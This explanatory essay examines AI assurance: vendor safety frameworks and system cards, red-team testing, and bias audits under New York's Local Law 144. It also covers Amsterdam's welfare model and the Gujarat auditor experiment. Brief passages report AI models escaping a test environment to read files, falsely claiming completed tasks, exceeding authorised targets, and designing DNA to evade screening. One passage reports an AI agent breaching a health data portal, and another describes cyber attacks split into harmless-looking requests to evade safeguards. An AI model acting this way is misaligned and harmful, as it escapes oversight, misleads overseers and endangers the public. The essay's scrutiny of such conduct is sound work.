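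Anthropic is also open about some weak methods. In ExploitGym, a test of cyber attacks, the model under test always judged whether it had exploited the intended flaw or another one. In another test, the model designed DNA fragments to get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic doubts that a good score on this test means the fragments would work in a laboratory.

The claim about automating research is one of the most important, but it has some of the thinnest public evidence. Anthropic's framework treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. The company gave most weight to its staff's experience of working with Mythos 5.1, which did not seem close to replacing them. It described the model's typical mistakes, such as stating guesses as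 facts, but quoted no examples. It also removed many of its measures of research speed from the public risk report because they were sensitive.

METR reached a similar conclusion, but its review was not independent in the sense that mattered in the worked example. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, in which the model was weaker at tasks that needed judgement. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold.

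The outside tests of the cyber safeguards were more direct. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to reproduce known attacks. It reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic examined the transcripts and found that one was permitted repair work, while the other ten had split an attack into requests that looked harmless. Four of those ten produced a working attack, always with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. That may be right, but Anthropic decided which findings counted against its own product.

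Outside testing can change a model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its external filters turned off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test, and released the model on 17 November. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection in case the filters failed.

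Customers and safety researchers may also receive different accounts of the same model. On its launch page, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a new evaluation, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier model without production safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded its account of the alignment tests six days later, warning that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. A customer who read only the launch page would not have seen that warning.

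### From a test result to a release decision

Applying a vendor's framework is less simple than it appears, because the threshold for triggering a safeguard is usually written as a sentence, and somebody has to judge whether a model's test scores satisfy it.

A model crosses Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Testing this directly would mean trying to build such a weapon, so Anthropic used substitute tasks. In one, the model had to study measurements of RNA sequences and then design better sequences. Dyno had given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018, and the company defined a "notable" result as an average above the 75th percentile of their scores. Mythos 5.1 passed that mark in eight attempts, and on one part of the task its best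 attempt beat the top human score.

In a separate exercise, five biologists, two of them plant disease specialists, each worked with an AI specialist on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' work from that of the other biologists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

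Anthropic decided that the model was not replacing scarce expertise, though these results could suggest that it was. Its reason was that experts who worked with the model found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch, and none rated it as highly as a world-leading colleague. But most of the experts used an earlier version with its safety training removed. Anthropic suspected that this version was somewhat worse in these respects than the final one, which would mean that the exercise understated the danger. The company acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence, and it gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than some of its other models even though it had not declared the threshold crossed.

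The decision therefore rested on a judgement about the model's weaknesses, since the high scores did not settle it. That judgement has been getting harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, published in June, had already described the company's CB-2 decision as much less clear than earlier ones.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's decision that the newer model also had not crossed the threshold, but asks what score would have changed that decision. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for another recent Claude model. Readers can't tell how high that estimate would have to be before Anthropic declared the threshold crossed.

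A vendor can respond to uncertainty in different ways. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 could help somebody with basic scientific training make a known weapon, so it assumed the model could and applied the corresponding safeguards. In tests of manipulation, a version without the usual safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated influence campaigns, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold. But the company called this result inconclusive and did not treat the threshold as crossed.

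Anthropic had two fair reasons for doubting the test. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish a capable model from a very capable one, and Claude simulated the campaigns' targets, so nobody knew whether real people would have believed the messages. The fully trained model also refused the tasks. But an inconclusive result may be good enough for a vendor and not for the affected public, who have a lower threshold for concern, and under a voluntary framework the vendor decides whose threshold applies.

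The disagreement is sharper over automated research, where Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. Days before Mowshowitz reviewed the November card, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that version 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. If METR measured the same thing, its central estimate is just below the threshold and its upper estimate is far above it. That would count as a crossing under a cautious policy, but not under one that required proof.

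Comparisons between companies are harder still. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated that model Critical for cyber security. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers but said it was approaching the higher one. Yet Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of the Firefox browser's code that lacked some of the usual defences. Readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous or its scale is stricter.

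### When the vendor revises the threshold

Some revisions change only the tests. Anthropic no longer relies on many of its automated tests of AI research, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them, and it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It also plans to drop the DNA screening test. There is no point in keeping a test that every new model passes, but Anthropic's assessments now depend more on staff experience and internal measures, which outsiders can check less easily than a score.

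Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It argued that rules on how its models behave and how people use them would address persuasion better. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would change the risk the world already faced. It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

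Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. The company explained that research had improved its understanding of these risks.

Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and added regular risk reports, public safety goals and outside review of some reports. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. It also found that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that one company might not be able to achieve the strongest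 protections alone, and that governments had been slow to act.

These are serious reasons, and a threshold written in 2023 may be a poor guide to a model built in 2026. But the argument about competition would excuse almost any developer from almost any burdensome promise, because there is nearly always a rival. The promise to pause also gave people who relied on it a way to predict what Anthropic would do after a bad result. The newer documents provide more information about risk but a weaker basis for that prediction.

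Revisions can also make it impossible to check a vendor against its earlier standard. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A reader cannot tell from GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating whether the model would have met the 2023 rule, because the rating describes the model's abilities and the rule applied to the remaining risk.

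### The vendors' case

Vendors can run tests that nobody else could. In CoBench, an internal evaluation, Anthropic gave its model the company's code, logs and staff messages from a past moment and asked it to diagnose faults that engineers had later solved. An outside assessor would need years of Anthropic's private records to build such a test. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

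Commercial reputation gives vendors another reason to look for faults, because a bank will not keep paying for a model that falsely reports that it has finished its work. Such faults also matter for safety. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes findings that a company seeking only to reassure people would have left out. The model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models, but was less honest under pressure than other recent ones. It escaped the limits of an outside partner's test environment to read files. Anthropic also disclosed that it had recently raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

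Some findings are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model designed DNA to evade screening, for example, might help someone do the same. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its Mythos Preview risk report, but showed them to technical staff and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. It asked those readers to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. This is better than leaving a gap unexplained, but the public still has to trust readers the company chose.

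In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details should stay confidential and that other details need an expert to interpret them. They conclude that no amount of publication can by itself justify trust in the leading developers. They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given what has happened in other industries. They want independent experts to examine the private evidence and publish conclusions that others can use.

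### Independent scores

Several groups have graded what the companies publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Most frameworks did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or specify which model abilities would make it pause development.

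The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asked eight experts to grade eight companies for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. They used 35 indicators, covering what companies publish and how they behave. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. None scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival. Expert grades depend heavily on which experts give them, but a campaigning group has little obvious reason to rank these three companies above the rest.

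The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose, with one point for each of 100 kinds of information, such as the origin of training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes in the indicators and the list of companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's high score does not show that its models are safer, because a developer could score well by publishing everything about a dangerous model.

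All these scores predate the 2026 system cards and Anthropic's version 3.0. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale for how much confidence an outside audit can provide, and placed the best current practice in AI at the lowest level. The second level would require more access to private information and less reliance on the company's own statements. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers or promote such assessments, and so might benefit from its recommendations. They include staff of METR, whose assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

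## Affected publics and the evidence they can use

Suppose an employer's software ranks job applications and puts one applicant near the bottom. The vendor may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the employer may have read the vendor's SOC 2 report before buying the software. Neither document would help the applicant find out whether the software treated them fairly. The applicant did not choose the software, cannot test it and has no contract to cancel.

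People affected by an AI system need to know that it is in use, because they cannot question a tool they have never heard of. They also need evidence about how it affects people like them. A hiring tool that is right about 90 per cent of applicants could still be wrong about half of those who took time out of work to care for a child. Anyone who thinks a result is wrong needs to be able to reach somebody with the power to change it. An organisation also has to be responsible for the outcome, or the vendor and the employer can each blame the other.

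### A British study of public attitudes

A British government unit wanted to know how to talk to the public about AI assurance, so researchers for Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) recruited 35 people across the UK, of varied ages, ethnic groups, social classes and attitudes to technology. Each person joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. The first covered trust in general, and the second covered particular terms, such as "safety testing" and "bias audit", in relation to personalised healthcare, lesson planning, face recognition on phones and driverless cars.

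None of them had heard of AI assurance, but they quickly understood it by comparing it with car safety tests and school inspections. They cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They did not trust developers to assess products they profit from selling, and wanted an independent body with technical expertise to do it. Some were wary even of "performance testing" because they thought a company would do it to improve its product rather than to protect anyone.

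Most participants did not want details. They liked certificates, which they compared to the British Lion mark on eggs, and a certificate from an independent expert body would have been enough for most products. For driverless cars, many participants also wanted to see other people using the cars safely before they would get into one.

The least popular kind of certificate was for "an AI product developed by a certified AI company". Participants assumed that such a company would check its own products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is similar, since it covers the company and not the product.

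Participants found assurance about fairness unconvincing. Most struggled to see how software could treat job applicants unfairly, although some participants from ethnic minorities and some who knew more about AI were aware of the risk. Others doubted that biased humans could check a machine for bias. Many also thought the term "bias audit" was jargon.

The study had only thirty-five participants, too few to represent a country. The government had commissioned it to learn how to communicate, so participants reacted to words and short descriptions rather than real evidence. They also spoke mostly as people deciding whether to use a product, and someone an employer has already rejected might want much more detail. If a government designed assurance around what reassured these participants, it might drop bias audits, which New York City requires for some hiring tools.

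### How New York's bias audit works

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions in New York City. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit compares how often people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group get through. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, which gives a number called the impact ratio. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job:

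| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, suggests discrimination and deserves a closer look. The women's ratio here is just above that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scored 0.4 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

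Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can miss differences between groups among the top scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 35 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is 43 per cent of men's.

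Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and criticised many for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools. They also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race. In the first example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 15 of them. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 38 per cent and their impact ratio 0.76, below the four-fifths line. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that missing data could often hide a result like this.

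The audit also has to cover only race and sex, so an applicant who suspects that a tool marks people down for age or disability may learn nothing about that from the results.

### Who commissions and publishes the audits

The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. But most employers rent their software from a vendor, and usually neither they nor their auditor can examine its training data or inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor largely free to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

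Employers have even more discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore rent the same software, and only one might need an audit.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested what a job seeker could learn in practice by having 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

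These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided theirs was exempt. The students could also have missed a report in an obscure part of a website, or a notice sent only to applicants. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether there was anything to publish.

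Grossman and Milgrom argue that buyers should read a seller's silence as bad news. This reasoning fails for job seekers under Local Law 144, because they can't tell an employer that uses no automated hiring tool from one that is hiding a bad audit result. Silence would be suspicious if every employer had to publish either an audit or a statement that it used no such tool.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors in a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

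Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results, but they have a motive not to, because a poor result could help a regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Fines under the law run to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination case could cost much more.

Even an applicant who found an audit would have trouble using it. Most audits were tables with little explanation, and none contained enough information for an applicant to decide whether to apply. An applicant can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer need not provide one unless a different law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. The applicant could look for a job elsewhere, but that employer might use the same tool without saying so.

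### What the Comptroller found

Local Law 144 does not let rejected applicants sue. They can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. New York's State Comptroller audited the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in findings published that December, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises.

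The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

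A lack of complaints was very weak evidence that the tools were fair, because applicants seldom knew that an employer had used one, and those who did know and called the helpline probably did not get through.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The law firm defends companies in such investigations, so it has a reason to emphasise the threat, but its advice suggests that employers may now find silence riskier.

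In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that another review by the Comptroller had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city still had no complete inventory. A spokesman replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested a tool for bias before relying on it and consulted some of the people the tool would affect. The tool, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), examined applications for social assistance. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of information to label each application as worth investigating or not. A city employee then checked the result. The city hoped the model would treat applicants more equally than its staff did and be better at identifying which applications needed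 investigation.

The first version was biased against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical blog post. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and their later tests convinced the city that the model was fair. When a journalist requested the code and documents in 2023, the city released everything at once. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this openness to the city's confidence in its work. Other authorities had done far less to check for bias. Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its own for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

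The Participatieraad, a citizens' council through which welfare recipients and others advise the city on work and income, was not convinced by the tests and objected to the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been reviewing the city's AI systems as an informal adviser, also objected. According to the Pulitzer Center, he told reporters that he nearly fell out of his chair when he saw a plan to have an algorithm assess every welfare applicant for possible fraud. Much of this opposition was about whether the city should treat people who ask for help as suspects, which a lower error rate doesn't resolve.

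The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications from April to July 2023. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that the model still proved neither fair nor effective. The Digital Speaker adds that the bias had changed direction and the model now singled out Dutch nationals and women. Reweighting had corrected the results on old cases, but new applicants evidently differed from the old ones in ways that affected the results. For much the same reason, the drone tool's test result did not hold in the snow.

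The alderman responsible, a member of the city's executive, decided to end the project. Two parties on the elected city council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found, which took place in March 2024. On 17 April the councillors agreed to stop the project, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

Officials had trusted the developers' tests enough to start the pilot, and its results persuaded the alderman and the councillors to end it. The welfare recipients had objected beforehand, but this did not prevent the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participatieraad with "valuable input" on the model's design and use. The council may well have provided it, but that does not mean it had the power to reject the system. If the pilot had gone well, the city might have adopted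 Smart Check over the recipients' objections.

Amsterdam still deserves credit for running a limited pilot, giving outsiders what they needed to check its work, and stopping when the results were bad. If the city had relied on the laboratory tests alone, it would have put the model into service without knowing it was biased.

### Who may scrutinise a public service

In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), Louise Yorke of University College London analysed what 37 official documents require of public bodies that use AI. These laws, policies and guides were current in October 2026, and 19 came from the UK and 18 from the EU. Under both sets, public bodies or their suppliers are expected to test AI and have people oversee it, but the organisation doing the testing can mostly choose its own measures and pass marks.

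In the UK, responsibility falls mainly on the public body that uses a tool, even if it bought the tool. That body publishes a transparency record, which gives the role, but not the name, of the person responsible for the tool and describes how people can seek a review or, where relevant, challenge a result. But the official template lets the body leave the model's details blank for some ready-made tools. Someone affected by a mistake may therefore know whom to contact but not which model produced it.

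EU law gives people firmer rights. Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, and people subject to certain decisions can demand an explanation. Some information about high-risk systems goes into a public database, while supervisors can see more detailed documents. Companies that break the rules face fines, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

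The right to an explanation applies only when there is a decision to explain. Yorke is more concerned with AI that sorts or summarises information before anyone makes a decision, for example by grouping the public's responses to a consultation. Someone whose complaint about housing was grouped under "crime" might never find out, and would have no decision to appeal.

An experiment in the same study shows how easily that could happen. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions and settings. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the version. For example, when an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial trouble, GPT-4o put the question under law and crime with five versions and under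 social welfare with the other three.

A public body could honestly report the same accuracy for any of these versions, but its choice of version would change the outcome for about a quarter of the questions. It could also raise the reported figure by leaving out every question on which the versions disagreed. When Yorke did this, the main version's measured accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79 per cent, although no labels changed.

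The amount of human review was just as sensitive to the setup. Yorke applied one rule for sending uncertain answers to a person, and it flagged 0.9 per cent of answers under one version and 41 per cent under another. The common assurance that "a human checks uncertain cases" could therefore mean that a person checks very few answers or a large share of them. The experiment used one old model on one task, and part of the variation in review rates may come from the way Yorke extracted the model's confidence scores. The documents set out what public bodies should do, which may differ from what they do.

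### Late notice and lawsuits

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions online by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

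Medicare's patients had not chosen the agent, and even a patient who read everything OpenAI had published about its models would not have known that one of them had got into the portal. If the effects had been worse, Australians would have lost about three months in which they could have protected themselves, because of the delay. The government also could not check OpenAI's account of the damage during that time.

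Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more US states followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

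The states are disputing an assurance claim. They allege that people relied on OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as safe, which remains unproven. Litigation gives the company a chance to answer in detail. It can also produce evidence that no voluntary disclosure would, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify. But a lawsuit usually comes after somebody has been hurt, and it requires a claimant who knows about the harm and can connect it to the product, which a rejected job applicant in New York usually cannot do.

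### Whether laypeople can judge technical risk

Many engineers doubt that the public has much to contribute to assurance, and the British focus groups give them some support. Participants judged products by brand name and by how professional a website looked, and many took "governance" to mean legislation rather than a company's internal controls. Most did not see bias as a serious risk. People who reason like this could not have found the flaw in Smart Check by reading its code, and would be even less able to judge an argument that a model is incapable of scheming. They might also accept a dangerous system because a famous company made it, or reject a safe one that is unfamiliar.

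Estimating the probability that a system is unsound requires expertise. But an audience's threshold also depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and affected people know more about their own stakes than engineers do. A welfare recipient can explain what an investigation does to a family waiting for rent money. Recipients may also recognise that an odd-looking application has an innocent explanation the developers have not considered, such as seasonal work.

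People who did not receive welfare benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, according to a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. Offering a right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic opposition. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems.

Which members of the public take part also matters. The few participants in the British study who recognised the risk of bias included some from ethnic minorities, who are more likely to suffer from it. A small panel without any of them might have advised the government to focus on other risks.

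Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine the two kinds of knowledge. In their framework, an outside assessor examines the data, the model and test results, and has interview questions for everyone with a stake in the system, from the organisation's leaders to affected communities. They tried the framework on a company's document-sorting tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then asked six experts for their opinions. The framework helped them find problems specific to each system, but they ran both trials themselves and say that larger and longer studies are needed to establish its practical value.

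Interviews of this kind work best when people have already experienced a system's effects or can easily imagine them. A housing applicant can say how a wrong decision would harm them. Nobody has comparable experience of a model that hides its aims, so the public would have to rely on an expert to judge whether a model is doing so. Participants in the British study were clear that this expert should not profit from the product.

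## Who chooses, pays and admits the assessor

Participants in the British focus groups wanted an independent expert to check AI products. In practice, the company selling the product usually picks the expert, decides what the expert may examine and often influences what the public reads afterwards. When the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor, the arrangement is called auditee-pays. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and New York's bias auditors work this way.

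Suppose the drone vendor wants an outside laboratory to test its image-sorting tool. One laboratory has failed half the tools it has examined and another has failed almost none, so the vendor hires the lenient one. This can mislead the army even if nobody lies. The lenient laboratory may sincerely believe in its test, but more unsound tools will pass it, so a pass is weaker evidence that a tool is sound. Other laboratories will also notice that the lenient one gets the work, which gives them a reason to make their own tests easier.

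The vendor can also shape the finding by limiting the laboratory's access. If the vendor trained the tool on the test images, a laboratory that has three days and can query the tool but not see the training data cannot discover this. Its report may miss the main fault even if it is accurate about everything the laboratory examined.

Control of publication affects whether and when the army learns of a fault the laboratory has found. The contract may let the vendor cut passages from the report, delay it or keep it private. The army then sees filtered results, which affect its probabilities as worked out earlier. The words "independently tested" can be used even when the vendor has used all three forms of control, and a reader who sees only those words cannot tell whether it used any of them.

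### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how assessors are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

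*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said audit results were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

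The researchers and the regulator then changed the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, chosen at random. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the reform worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
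- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of these plants too, without telling the auditors that this might happen. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

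The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. The researchers suggest that a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one. Inventing a reading also costs less than measuring, and auditors seem to have reported narrow compliance even for some very clean plants.

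| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported about 84 per cent of readings as within the limit, when only 56 per cent were. At least a third of the passing readings the regulator received were therefore false. Under the reform, about 8 per cent of passing readings were false.

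About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the economists belong, reports a fall of 28 per cent. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

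The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

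### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment shows that the whole package made auditors more truthful. Every reformed plant got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the effect of each is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient, and without an adequate fee they would skip the measurements.

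The bonus for accuracy began later than the rest of the reform, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been gradually falling as they cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more candid, but no group of plants received the reform without the bonus in the second year, so another change at the same time might explain the jump.

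The experiment rules out the possibility that the reform simply attracted more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reform. Extra income alone cannot explain the change either, since a firm could have spent it on better audits under both systems.

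The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. J-PAL's case study does not report whether audits under the statewide scheme have stayed honest.

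### Choosing an auditor and paying one

Gujarat's later scheme is based on the assumption that a plant can safely pay its auditor as long as it doesn't choose the auditor. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, gives that assumption some support. Participants, whose average age was about 20, played firms or auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence of whether a firm's practices were good or bad, then filed a report. Pensamiento and Valdés kept the auditor's fee at 60 tokens but varied who paid it and how auditors were matched with firms.

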